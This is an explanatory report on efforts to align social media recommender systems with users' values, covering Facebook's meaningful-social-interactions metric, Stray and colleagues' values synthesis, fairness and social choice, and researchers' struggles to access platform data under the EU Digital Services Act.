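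TikTok researchers also turned to surveys because users give so little negative feedback, as they explain in *USM* (2024).

A second Meta measure has more of the validity evidence that the Twitter study lacked. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They interviewed eight people about how they understood the question, then collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Users' average answers for each type of content correlated at 0.63 with answers to a "worth your time" question and at 0.58 with answers about interests, so the measures partly overlapped. In a 14-day live test, ranking partly by predicted answers improved engagement, retention and content quality.

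All eight interviewees were American, which is weak support for a survey in 18 countries. The larger doubt is whether the survey question measures what users value. Bakhshi and colleagues chose it because it predicts whether people come back the next day, which is what the company wants, but a user who regrets every evening on the app could truthfully answer "very likely".

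## Case studies and expert consultations on values for recommenders, 2019 to 2022

Someone has to decide what serving users means before anyone can measure whether a recommender does it. In the Twitter study, three researchers decided this by choosing the "See less often" button as their anchor. A team at Meta did so by choosing a survey question that predicted return visits. From 2020, Jonathan Stray and a growing group of collaborators studied how companies make these decisions and asked who else should have a say. Much of this work took place at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with roughly 100 member organisations from industry, universities, civil society and the media. Members that funded it included Facebook and Google, whose products Stray wrote about.

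### Facebook's and YouTube's new measures

In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray (2020) used public posts, published interviews, financial reports and papers by employees to reconstruct two cases in which a large platform seemed to have changed its objective for its users' benefit.

One case is the "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) score that Facebook introduced in 2018. In December 2017, Facebook researchers wrote that passive scrolling could make people feel worse, while interacting with people they cared about could do them good. A month later, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told his product teams to aim for meaningful interactions instead of relevant content. He told investors that the company measured these by asking a panel of thousands of people what content they found most meaningful.

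This score was only indirectly related to well-being. Earlier research had linked active use to well-being, the panel said which interactions were meaningful, and a model predicted those interactions from behaviour. Facebook published nothing on whether users' well-being improved. Stray thought this and the lack of any recorded consultation with users were perhaps the biggest weakness of both his cases. He was more impressed that related changes to video recommendations had cut time spent on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, and concluded that large companies will give up some engagement for social ends.

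Documents leaked in 2021 suggest that conclusion was too generous. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported for the *Wall Street Journal* that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared users might eventually leave. Facebook wanted the new ranking to reverse the decline, and it accepted less time spent on the platform in exchange for more engagement of other kinds. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as expected, but comments fell more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly improved.

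The documents also describe an internal points system for measuring success:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points for whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The score did not depend on what a comment said. BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained to Facebook about the success of its own post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments earned as many points as 480,000 likes before multipliers.

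Facebook had early warnings about its new ranking algorithm. Its data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. In April 2019, company researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that 80% of its posts were negative, up from half, and blamed the new algorithm. Parties in Spain said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. A party that goes negative has an obvious reason to blame Facebook, and so did BuzzFeed, which had lost traffic. But the parties' accounts agree with the company's own findings about viral posts. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true of some countries, but it doesn't address the complaint that the new ranking rewarded anger.

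Staff had a partial remedy, which was to reduce "downstream MSI", a term in the formula that raised a post's rank if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Reducing the term for civic and health posts led to less false content spreading, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI as a proxy for well-being, and two years later was using it to decide whether to correct harm that MSI had caused. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* recommends revising a proxy regularly, but that works only if whoever revises it judges the result by a different measure.

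The scholarly review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* uses the history of Facebook's algorithm to illustrate how little control engineers have over the outcome when they change a metric. This explanation fits 2018 well but 2020 less so, because by then the engineers had found a change that helped and management limited its use.

Stray's other case is YouTube, which from 2012 to 2016 pursued a target of one billion hours of viewing a day. Engineers looked for changes that would add as little as 0.2% to watch time, and found about 150 in 2016 alone. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering, had argued for watch time as the measure, saying that viewers were "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. The company later found that longer viewing did not always mean a good experience. Around 2015 it began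 using surveys that asked users whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations.

YouTube engineers described the resulting system in 2019, dividing its objectives into engagement and satisfaction. Their examples of satisfaction were liking a video and leaving a rating, but other platforms count likes as engagement. YouTube has said little about what its measures cover or what they achieved. It did accept a temporary loss of watch time when it demoted tabloid-style videos, which is better evidence for Stray's conclusion than Facebook's 5%.

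Stray derived a general procedure from these cases. A company should identify the community its system affects and involve it, choose a measure of well-being with its help, use the measure to judge the team and perhaps to train the algorithm, and keep checking the results. He didn't think giving each user more control would be enough, because most people never change the default settings, and choices that suit each person can still be bad for everyone together. For example, a shop's recommender could satisfy every customer and still make products with a large carbon footprint more common.

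Stray called this kind of work "narrow alignment" in the Partnership on AI blog post *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*. He considered it worth doing for its own sake and much easier than aligning artificial general intelligence, because people can learn from how existing systems behave. He wrote that it may also give insight into the general problem, a possibility Vendrov and Nixon had relied on much more heavily a year earlier.

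### Values engineering

Vendrov and Nixon joined Stray on his next paper, together with Steven Adler of the Partnership on AI and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of CHAI, although their employer withheld their names from the earlier versions. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, which first appeared in 2020, looked at how companies had modified recommenders to serve values such as accuracy, diversity and well-being. They found the same three steps in most cases:

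1. **Identify.** Designers notice a bad outcome and give it a name. For instance, users keep opening videos that turn out not to match their titles, and the designers define "clickbait".
2. **Operationalize.** They find a way to detect it. Early systems used simple measures such as how quickly people came back from a page. Most large platforms later paid people to label examples and trained a classifier on the labels, which worked better.
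3. **Adjust.** They change how much of it the system recommends. They can add it to the training objective, refuse to launch changes that increase it, or move individual items up or down at the moment of ranking.

Stray and his co-authors call this practice values engineering. Spotify applied it to fairness. A few stars tend to get most of the attention in music, and artists who get none may leave the service, so the company defined a playlist as fair if it included artists at different levels of popularity. That definition is easy to compute, but it does not account for attributes such as the artists' sex or nationality, so a playlist of songs only by men could satisfy it.

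Stray and colleagues criticize values engineering as reactive. Companies deal with problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread, and each fix can take months or years. A fix can also create a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, a company that stops optimizing for clicks to reduce clickbait may optimize for time spent instead and make the app more addictive. The criticism that would matter most to fairness researchers is that designers notice the problems that affect them and their friends, and judge what counts as a problem by their own moral views. They may therefore take a long time to identify a problem that affects a group nobody on the team belongs to.

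The paper makes four proposals for better methods, drawing on alignment research. The first is to agree on measures and standard tests for each kind of recommender, building on the well-being statistics that governments already use. The second is to involve users and other affected people in designing and running the system. The third is to learn values through continuing interaction instead of from a fixed set of labels. This proposal draws on work such as inverse reward design, a method from Hadfield-Menell and other Berkeley researchers in which a machine treats the objective it was given as evidence of what its designers wanted, not as the literal goal. A feed built this way might rely on its weights for the kinds of post its designers had in mind, but much less for a new format such as live video. The fourth is to rely on considered judgments, for example by showing people a summary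 of their past month's use and asking whether they are happy with it.

Only the third proposal comes mainly from alignment research. The first draws more on public policy and development economics, the second on the established field of participatory design, and the fourth as much on political philosophy and bioethics as on alignment. This mix of sources made the programme easier for people outside AI safety to join, but it also weakens the claim that those people needed alignment research to arrive at these proposals.

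The main example of participation is WeBuildAI, a project with a charity that matches donated food to volunteer drivers and local distributors. Researchers helped drivers, donors, recipients and staff build models of how each would trade off factors such as travel time, neighbourhood poverty and the time since a recipient's last donation. For each new donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings using a voting rule. The researchers reported that donations were distributed better and that participants thought the process was fairer. This approach would be harder to use on a social media platform, because it has billions of users who don't share a task.

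In September 2020 the Partnership on AI held a workshop on recommenders for 40 researchers, product managers, policy experts, journalists and campaigners. According to the Partnership's *Beyond Engagement*, participants who ran recommenders said that only 1–2% of their users ever adjusted a control. The workshop produced five suggestions. Platforms should build better controls, develop standard survey questions, and pay some users to answer questions regularly, since volunteers supply too little data. They should also score whole feeds rather than single items, because ten worthwhile articles about the same politician make a poor front page. Users should be able to choose among feeds from different providers, so that someone who trusts the BBC could use a ranking it designed. The workshop's reading list included Russell's *Human Compatible* and inverse reward design alongside papers on fairness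 in recommendation.

### How the 2022 synthesis compiled its list of values

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a 2022 synthesis, was the largest of these projects. Stray and colleagues began by merging four existing compilations: a survey of AI ethics documents, a set of well-being measures for AI, a standard for ethical design, and the BBC's research on what its audience needs. They then added virtues from several cultures, the feminist ethic of care, African philosophies that emphasize bonds between people, and known issues such as polarization.

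The Partnership on AI then consulted about 40 people from its member organisations. In a survey, participants chose a type of recommender and rated how important each value was for it. They also discussed the list in small groups at a workshop. According to the journal version, published in 2024, 14 of the 29 participants who identified themselves came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities, and almost all participants were based in the United States. Stray and colleagues then combined the original list with every value that came up in the workshop transcripts, in a follow-up survey or in literature that participants had suggested, and merged and edited the result over several rounds. The 2022 list has 31 values, to which the 2024 version adds entertainment.

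For each value, the synthesis gives an example of how to measure it and of a design that might promote it:

| Value | Example of a measure | Example of a design |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Survey item: "I have felt accepted by my friends" | A "Celebrate" button, as on LinkedIn |
| Knowledge | Quizzes about the news | News recommenders, trending topics |
| Tolerance | Measures of polarization | Favouring civil conversations |
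| Environmental sustainability | Carbon footprint of products | Steering shoppers to climate-friendly options |
| Progress | The UN's Human Development Index | None known |

Many of these measures describe people's lives or whole countries, and factors other than recommenders usually explain most of the variation. A company could collect them for years without learning whether its feed had affected them.

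The consultation is good evidence that experts considered these values relevant, but it shows little about how many people cared about each value or how strongly, because Stray and colleagues began with everything that anyone had mentioned. Participants rated the values' importance, but the 2022 paper reports no ratings and deliberately leaves the list unranked. Ordinary users contributed only indirectly, mainly through the BBC's research. People who don't use a platform but are harmed by what others read there had no obvious representatives except the campaigners.

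An unranked list also provides no way to choose between values when they conflict. The synthesis notes that free expression and safety conflict when one user's post makes another feel threatened. And a company can nearly always find something on the list that it is promoting. For example, Facebook could have defended MSI as promoting "connection", entry 16.

### Values instead of harms

People asked Stray and colleagues why they wrote about values when stopping recommenders from causing depression might seem more urgent than keeping users happy. They answered that recommenders can do good as well as harm, and a framework limited to harms would leave out the good. They also pointed out that a recommender has to select something. A rule against false news doesn't determine which true stories to show, and critics of optimizing a feed for engagement still have to propose another objective.

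The second reason is a standard argument in alignment research. It is a strong argument against replacing engagement altogether, but a weaker one against keeping engagement and adding prohibitions, as platforms already do when they remove or demote harmful posts. Such a system doesn't need a complete account of the good, but engagement still determines everything the rules don't cover.

Talk of harms also makes it clear that somebody is affected and may be entitled to have the harm stopped. The synthesis loses this by listing values instead. Its list puts one user's safety from harassment alongside another user's wish for inspiration, which makes both look like goods to trade off.

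Using the word "values" also let the co-authors avoid choosing between their fields. They considered work on alignment, fairness, integrity (policing content that breaks a platform's rules) and well-being (a family of measures from health and public policy). They treated all four as concerned with what people "consider important in life", without trying to reconcile them. A specialist in fair ranking and a specialist in AI objectives could therefore work on the same document without first agreeing on a theory.

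The arrangement wasn't quite neutral. Fairness was number 23 of 31 entries on the list, while alignment wasn't listed because it supplied the paper's organizing question of how to make recommenders enact people's values. A researcher who considers fairness a requirement for any acceptable system, rather than one good among many, might reasonably have preferred a different arrangement.

### Fairness to consumers and to providers

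The synthesis covers fairness in detail, starting with whom a recommender might treat unfairly. Consumer fairness concerns how well it serves different groups of users, while provider fairness concerns how it distributes attention among the people whose work, goods or applications it ranks. Some systems need both. A home rental site, for example, should treat minority tenants and minority landlords fairly.

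A recommender may serve a small group badly because it has less data on them. The measure of success can also hide the problem. If older people read more slowly, a system that treats reading time as satisfaction will overestimate how much they like what it shows them. It rarely makes sense to equalize the quality of service by making recommendations worse for everyone else, because improving one user's feed need not harm another's.

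Providers are different because they compete for limited attention. Suppose a recruitment site estimates that Alice's relevance to an employer is 0.80 and Ben's is 0.79. It lists Alice first in every search, and employers give 60% of their attention to the first name and 40% to the second. Ben gets a third less attention than Alice, although his estimated relevance is only about 1% lower. The site could make attention proportional to relevance by listing Ben first in 48% of searches. This would lower the average relevance of the candidates employers look at by only about 0.1%.

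That correction relies on the scores being right. If the model underrates women because past employers did, making attention proportional to its scores will preserve the bias. The site could instead show qualified men and women at the same rate. Spotify's preference for less popular artists is a third standard, which deliberately departs from relevance. Choosing among the three requires a judgment about what is fair, which can't be calculated.

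### Social choice

To weigh the interests of many people at once, Stray and colleagues turn to social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Each person i gets a utility function, so that $u_i(\pi)$ is how good recommendation policy π is for that person. A social welfare function then combines the utilities into one number. The simplest adds them up:

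$$W(\pi) = \sum_i u_i(\pi)$$

Suppose a music service has 90 listeners with mainstream tastes and 10 with niche ones, and has to choose between three policies:

| Policy | Utility of each mainstream listener | Utility of each niche listener | Total | Worst-off listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 920 | 2 |
| B | 9.8 | 6 | 942 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 900 | 9 |

B is better than A both in total and for the worst-off, because well-served listeners give up a little so that the others can gain a lot. Researchers at Google have proposed a recommendation method that looks for such trades. The choice between B and C depends on the welfare function. Adding up utilities favours B, while a rule that puts the worst-off first favours C.

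Social choice is useful here partly because every recommender already combines preferences somehow. When a platform uses one group's likes and watch time to decide what another person sees, it is applying a voting rule. That rule was never put to a vote, but people can debate it once it is written down.

The synthesis acknowledges two large gaps in the theory. First, the theory takes utilities as given, but people may be misinformed or addicted, may have learnt to expect little, or may misstate their preferences to get a better result. A musician, for example, has a strong incentive to insist that his songs suit all listeners. Second, the theory does not settle who votes, on what, and which rights no vote can override.

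### Taking diversity from definition to design

Stray and colleagues show how a company might build a single value into its recommender by following a hypothetical news service that wants to expose readers to more political perspectives. The example draws on the experience of co-authors who worked on large recommenders, but it doesn't describe any one company.

The team first has to state why it wants diversity. Its aim here is tolerance, so it looks for "productive" diversity, in which people disagree constructively. It also studies how the plan could fail. Readers might already see a varied selection, and some experiments have found that exposure to opposing views makes people more polarized.

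A common measure of diversity takes the average distance between every pair of items in a list. If $p_i$ is the political position of article i on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the diversity of n articles is

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} |p_i - p_j|$$

Two articles from the far left and two from the far right score 1.33, while four articles spread evenly from far left to far right score 1.11. The formula therefore scores a polarized selection higher than a range of opinion, which is the opposite of what this team wants.

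The synthesis suggests instead asking raters whether each set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, then training a model to predict their answers. Because the model scores whole sets and most rankers score one article at a time, the team has to build a ranking step that is slower and needs more computation.

The team then tests the new ranking on old data and on a small group of users. If diversity rises and engagement falls, the team has to persuade colleagues that the trade-off is worthwhile. After launch, it limits how far later changes may reduce diversity, so that another team doesn't undo the work by accident. It keeps surveying readers to check that the model still matches human judgment. It also measures affective polarization, the difference in how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one, to find out whether tolerance has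 improved.

This process adds a study of side effects to the start of values engineering and a check on the outcome to the end. Facebook's 2018 change had a definition, a measure and a new ranking, and data scientists noticed that it was going wrong, but it had no measure of the original goal that could overrule the meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric. The hypothetical team could end up in the same position, because the synthesis leaves the final trade-off to negotiation inside the company.

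### Open problems and later projects

The synthesis ends with eight open problems. The first is that there is no agreed process for deciding which values count and who settles the trade-offs. Three others concern information from users: better measures of values, controls that more than a few percent of people will use, and feedback that doesn't come from behaviour. Two more are how to optimize for outcomes months or years away and how to tell what a recommender has caused. The remaining two are collaboration between companies and outside researchers, which depends on access to data, and policy-making that draws on several disciplines.

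Companies have since made progress on the problems they have a commercial reason to solve. Long-horizon training has spread, and Meta's 2026 model for Facebook Reels learns from survey answers. Outside researchers have taken part in some of this work. In a two-year collaboration, Meta employees, several universities and advocacy groups designed an experimental Facebook feed that responds to feedback from users who opt in, according to an account published by the Social Science Research Council.

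Progress has been slower on who decides what a recommender should aim for. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that outsiders survey users about whether they regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control of it. This would provide the public evaluation missing from both of Stray's case studies and would keep companies from choosing questions that suit them. But users could report a failure without being able to set the goal. The recent study of X described by Stanford HAI went further by comparing the feed with each user's stated personal values instead of a list chosen by experts, though it leaves out everyone else the feed affects.

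Participation has gone further in smaller settings. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* describes how a university involved its community in designing a system to monitor and improve well-being during the COVID-19 pandemic, and suggests that similar methods could help social media companies. A university or a food charity can find the people its system affects and ask them, but Stray wrote in 2020 that he saw no obvious way to ask a billion people to choose an objective, or even to word the question.

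## What researchers outside the platforms could see and test

Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's 2018 ranking change comes from documents leaked three years later. Facebook's staff had surveys, logs and experiments, and knew within months that something was wrong. Researchers elsewhere have had only the evidence they could get by joining a company, collecting it themselves or, since 2023, demanding it under European law.

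### What each kind of access can answer

| Access | A question it can answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking code and weights | Does a reply count for more than a like? | Which posts anybody saw |
| Posts and their engagement counts | Do angry posts get more replies? | Who saw them, and why |
| Individual histories | Did this user's feed narrow over a year? | What another feed would have done |
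| Power to run experiments | Did the ranking cause the change? | What happens when everyone's feed changes at once |

Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023, and X has released newer versions since. But the ranking formula multiplies each weight by a predicted probability, and in 2023 Twitter released neither the trained model that makes the predictions nor the data behind it. Outsiders therefore couldn't enter a real user's details and see which posts ranked highest. The published code may also differ from what the company is running, so Mick couldn't tell whether X had switched on its exclusion for posts that solicit replies.

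Researchers would need both individual histories and experiments to test Russell's claim that feeds change what people want. Histories could show that someone's tastes changed, but tastes also change for reasons unrelated to feeds.

### Comparing users without an experiment

A researcher who has user histories but can't run experiments might compare people who switch off the ranked feed with people who leave it on. In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) tested whether such comparisons work by checking them against Twitter's randomized experiments, each with millions of users, on four features: the ranked feed, recommended notifications sent to phones, recommended emails, and a filter that hides low-quality notifications.

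In each test, a randomly chosen control group never got the feature. The treatment group got it unless they opted out, as 1–10% did. To find the effect on people who kept the feature, the researchers divided the difference between the two groups' averages by the share who kept it:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}}{\text{share who kept the feature}}$$

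This assumes that people who opt out behave as if they had never had the feature.

In an invented example, 5% of users are enthusiasts who spend 50 minutes a day on the platform and always turn the ranked feed off. Everyone else spends 29 minutes with a chronological feed and 32 with a ranked one.

| Minutes a day | Ordinary users (95%) | Enthusiasts (5%) | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment group | 32 | 50 | 32.9 |
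| Control group | 29 | 50 | 30.05 |

The experiment gives the correct answer, (32.9 − 30.05) / 0.95 = 3 extra minutes. A researcher who saw only the treatment group would compare 32 with 50 and conclude that ranking cuts use by 18 minutes.

The real data gave similar results. For the ranked feed and both kinds of notification, the comparison suggested that personalization reduced time spent on Twitter, but the experiments showed an increase. For the filter, the comparison correctly showed that users blocked fewer strangers, but overestimated the reduction by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

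Milli and her co-authors then tried three standard methods of correcting for differences between users, based on twelve characteristics such as account age, number of followers and privacy settings. None of the methods came close to the experimental result. One of them gives some users more weight so that the two groups resemble each other. It passed the usual check for whether it had worked, so an outsider would have had no warning that the answer was wrong.

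The people who opt out may be heavy users who know where to find the settings. Or they may be the minority who like Twitter better without personalization and so use it more, in which case the setting is working as intended. Milli and colleagues couldn't rule out either explanation. They describe a catch-22 in which correcting for people's choices requires a good model of why they make them, but platforms offer choices partly because nobody has such a model.

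The twelve characteristics were rather thin and included no measure of how active users were shortly before they opted out. Richer user histories might do better. The benchmark for the ranked feed is also weaker than the others because the researchers dropped anyone who had switched back and forth between feeds, so the remaining groups were no longer strictly random. The finding concerns users who choose for themselves. Outsiders can do better when something beyond users' control changes what they see, such as a new ranking that reaches one country before another.

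Even so, the study is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that more data will make up for being unable to experiment. These comparisons got the direction of ranking's effect on Twitter use wrong, and that is a much easier question than whether ranking changes people's politics. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) warns that randomized trials also depend on assumptions, which researchers often overlook. For instance, changing every feed would give creators a reason to post differently, but a trial that changes a few thousand feeds does not.

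### Working inside a platform or with one

Milli did this work as an intern at Twitter, where Belli was an employee and Hardt a paid consultant. Twitter also supported the research, and the paper omits the length of the period it measured because the company considered the figures sensitive. The conclusion that randomized tests are hard to replace suits Twitter, which critics accuse of experimenting on users without their consent. The results are so lopsided that this gives little reason to doubt them, but outsiders can't check them.

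Employers can also decide whose names appear on a paper, as Vendrov and Nixon's employers did with *What are you optimizing for?* Readers of the early versions couldn't know who two of the five authors were or whom they worked for.

Researchers inside a platform also keep their access only as long as management allows it. Twitter had a team for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability, which Belli had helped to found. Twitter published research showing that its image-cropping software was more likely to cut out Black people than white people, and then planned to stop using the software. In November 2022, days after buying the company, Elon Musk dismissed nearly the whole team.

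Formal partnerships are meant to give academics access to a platform's internal data without making them employees. In the largest one, Meta worked with 17 outside academics to study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Meta covered the costs but didn't pay the academics. They had the final say over the papers' content, but Meta's staff kept control of the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model.

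One of the project's experiments replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months from late September 2020. Around the November election, Meta made emergency changes to its ordinary ranking to limit misinformation. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues argued in *Science* that these changes had reduced the share of untrustworthy news in ordinary feeds, so the experiment had compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less of it than usual. Meta had announced many of the emergency measures at the time, and both groups were still random samples of the same users. The experiment therefore remains good evidence about those three months, but weaker evidence about Facebook's ranking in a normal year. The academics could not have prevented this, because they did not control the ranked feed they used as a baseline.

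### Collecting data from outside

For years, the cheapest way for researchers to get platform data was a public interface (API), which let their programs request posts in bulk. From 2021, Twitter let approved academics download ten million tweets a month for free. It ended free access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking which public posts were spreading, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X (formerly Twitter) later charged $5,000 a month for its "Pro" tier.

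Meta and TikTok now offer research interfaces, but these omit a lot of data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes a test in which researchers ran their own accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They recorded every post the apps delivered, then requested the same posts through the official interfaces. Instagram's interface excluded 49% of the Instagram posts because they came from accounts with too few followers to count as public. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. TikTok's interface also provided only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends to a browser.

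The missing information includes labels showing which posts a platform had demoted. Without them, a researcher can't tell whether a post failed to spread because users ignored it or because the platform demoted it. The test accounts were not real people, so the exact percentages may not hold for ordinary users, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much.

In data donation, users download their own records, which European privacy law entitles them to, and give them to researchers. Researchers get individual histories with the users' consent. But few people donate, those who do may not be typical users, and the company decides what goes in the file.

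A browser extension can go further and let outsiders run experiments. Milli, Carroll and their co-authors used one to collect the tweets in their 2023 survey. Stray then led a project at CHAI that used one to change what people saw. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) invited anyone to submit a ranking algorithm, with $60,000 in prizes and a test on real users for the best. The extension works like this:

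1. A participant opens Facebook, X or Reddit in a desktop browser. The extension collects as many posts as it can, up to a couple of hundred.
2. It sends their text, authors and engagement counts to the new algorithm.
3. The algorithm returns the posts in a new order. It can also drop some or insert others.
4. The extension displays the result, with the platform's advertisements still in place.

According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, all this has to happen in about half a second so that participants don't notice the delay. The challenge tested five algorithms from September 2024 to February 2025. CHAI paid for the tests, and the team included political scientists and economists. Two of the judges, Andy Guess and Joshua Tucker, had been among Meta's academic partners in 2020.

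Recruiting and paying 1,500 participants for each algorithm costs about $50,000, or $33 per person. A sample of that size gives researchers an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The required sample grows with the square of the precision, so detecting an effect half as large would take 6,000 people and about $200,000 for each algorithm. A platform that put five million users in each group could detect an effect almost 60 times smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, at least in behaviour it already records.

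The extension can't change feeds in phone apps, where people do much of their scrolling. It mostly reorders posts that the platform's recommender has already picked, so it can't show what a platform built around a different objective would offer. If an algorithm makes the feed dull and participants quit, the remaining group no longer matches the control group, so the project looked for changes that people would barely notice, which rules out some of the boldest ideas.

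Platforms can also retaliate. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University whose extension collected the political advertisements that volunteers saw. The company said it was protecting users' privacy.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess the "systemic risks" they create, including risks to elections, children and mental well-being. Article 40 entitles researchers to data for studying such risks.

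Since 2023, researchers have been able to demand public data under Article 40(12) by applying to the platform itself. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only what they need (European Commission, 2025). Article 40(4) covers data that isn't public, such as exposure logs, which record what each user saw (Ohme and Seiling, *Finally, Access*, 2026). To get this data, academics must convince the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, and the regulator then orders the platform to hand it over. That country is usually Ireland, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services (Coimisiún na Meán, *Researcher Survey Report*, 2025).

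The Commission's delegated act, a set of detailed rules, lays out the procedure for requesting data that isn't public. It took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). Article 40 doesn't let outsiders experiment on users, but the preamble to the delegated act lists the results of platforms' own A/B tests, or randomized trials, among the data that researchers might request. Given what happened with Twitter's data, those results could be more useful than any number of individual histories.

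Applicants have found the procedure difficult. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe asking for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team applied the day the official portal opened and got a refusal almost four months later for failing five of seven criteria. For example, they hadn't proved they were university researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. They concluded that an application is a legal procedure and needs lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start.

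Applicants also have to specify the data they want without knowing what a platform holds. *The Great Data Standoff*, by Bertaglia, Annabell and colleagues, treats this problem as built into the process. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a talk that these were still superficial in September 2026 (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026). Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Weller said that no application had yet succeeded.

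Researchers have had more success with public data, though this varies by platform. In March 2026 Bruns reported that X had rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok had approved about three-quarters. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains the Commission's finding that platforms may not use prices to restrict research or use contracts to ban researchers from scraping (copying public pages automatically). In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International free, unlimited use of its interface to study Hungary's election. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, by lawyers and a campaigner (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), describes the case.

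In July X promised to give eligible researchers free access, process applications faster and remove the contractual ban on scraping. The European Commission gave the company six months to do this (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026), although the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X may still block scraping by technical means. Musk is also trying to overturn the fine, with the US government's support, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

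Researchers outside Europe can apply too, so a team at Berkeley could use Article 40 to study a feed's effects on Europeans. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) notes that in August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the list of very large platforms and classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Britain is still debating what to do about data access. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) reports that a British expert group found researchers still faced significant barriers.

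### The platforms' reasons for refusing

Platforms object to giving outside researchers access on grounds of privacy, security and trade secrets. Facebook's history supports the privacy concern. In the 2010s an academic used a quiz app to collect Facebook data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used the app, and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A person's viewing history can also reveal an illness or their sexuality, even without a name attached.

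Bekavac and Palmieri reply that X can't call data too sensitive for researchers when it sells equivalent data to anyone with $5,000 a month. This is a good answer for public posts, but it doesn't settle whether exposure logs and private histories are too sensitive to share, and researchers would most need those to study changes in what people want. Goanta and Iamnitchi, who had good reason to resent the safeguards, wrote that as citizens they would be disappointed if Europe released such data without them.

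Security is also a reasonable concern, because a spammer who knew exactly how a platform detects posts that fish for replies could write posts that escape detection. Trade secrecy is a weaker argument for hiding ranking weights now that X publishes its own, but it still applies to trained models, which are expensive to build and which a competitor could profit from. Under Article 40, a platform that raises either objection to a request for non-public data must propose another way to provide what the researcher needs. Regulators can, for example, require researchers to analyse data in a secure facility without taking a copy away.

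### How access shaped the research

Researchers studied Twitter heavily, even though it was much smaller than Facebook or YouTube. It offered free data, employed academics and let users switch to a chronological feed, which researchers could compare with the ranked one. TikTok and YouTube offered outsiders much less, so findings about ranked feeds often come from Twitter, a text-based service full of journalists and politics, and may not apply to short-video feeds.

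Limited access probably explains why CHAI's researchers took so long to move from simulated users to real ones. The first measurement on a live platform required a job at Twitter, and the first experiments that needed no company's permission couldn't begin until somebody had built an extension and found the money. Access doesn't explain why the researchers began with proofs and simulations. They already worked that way before they took up recommenders, and they couldn't have learned what any user wanted from ten million free tweets a month.

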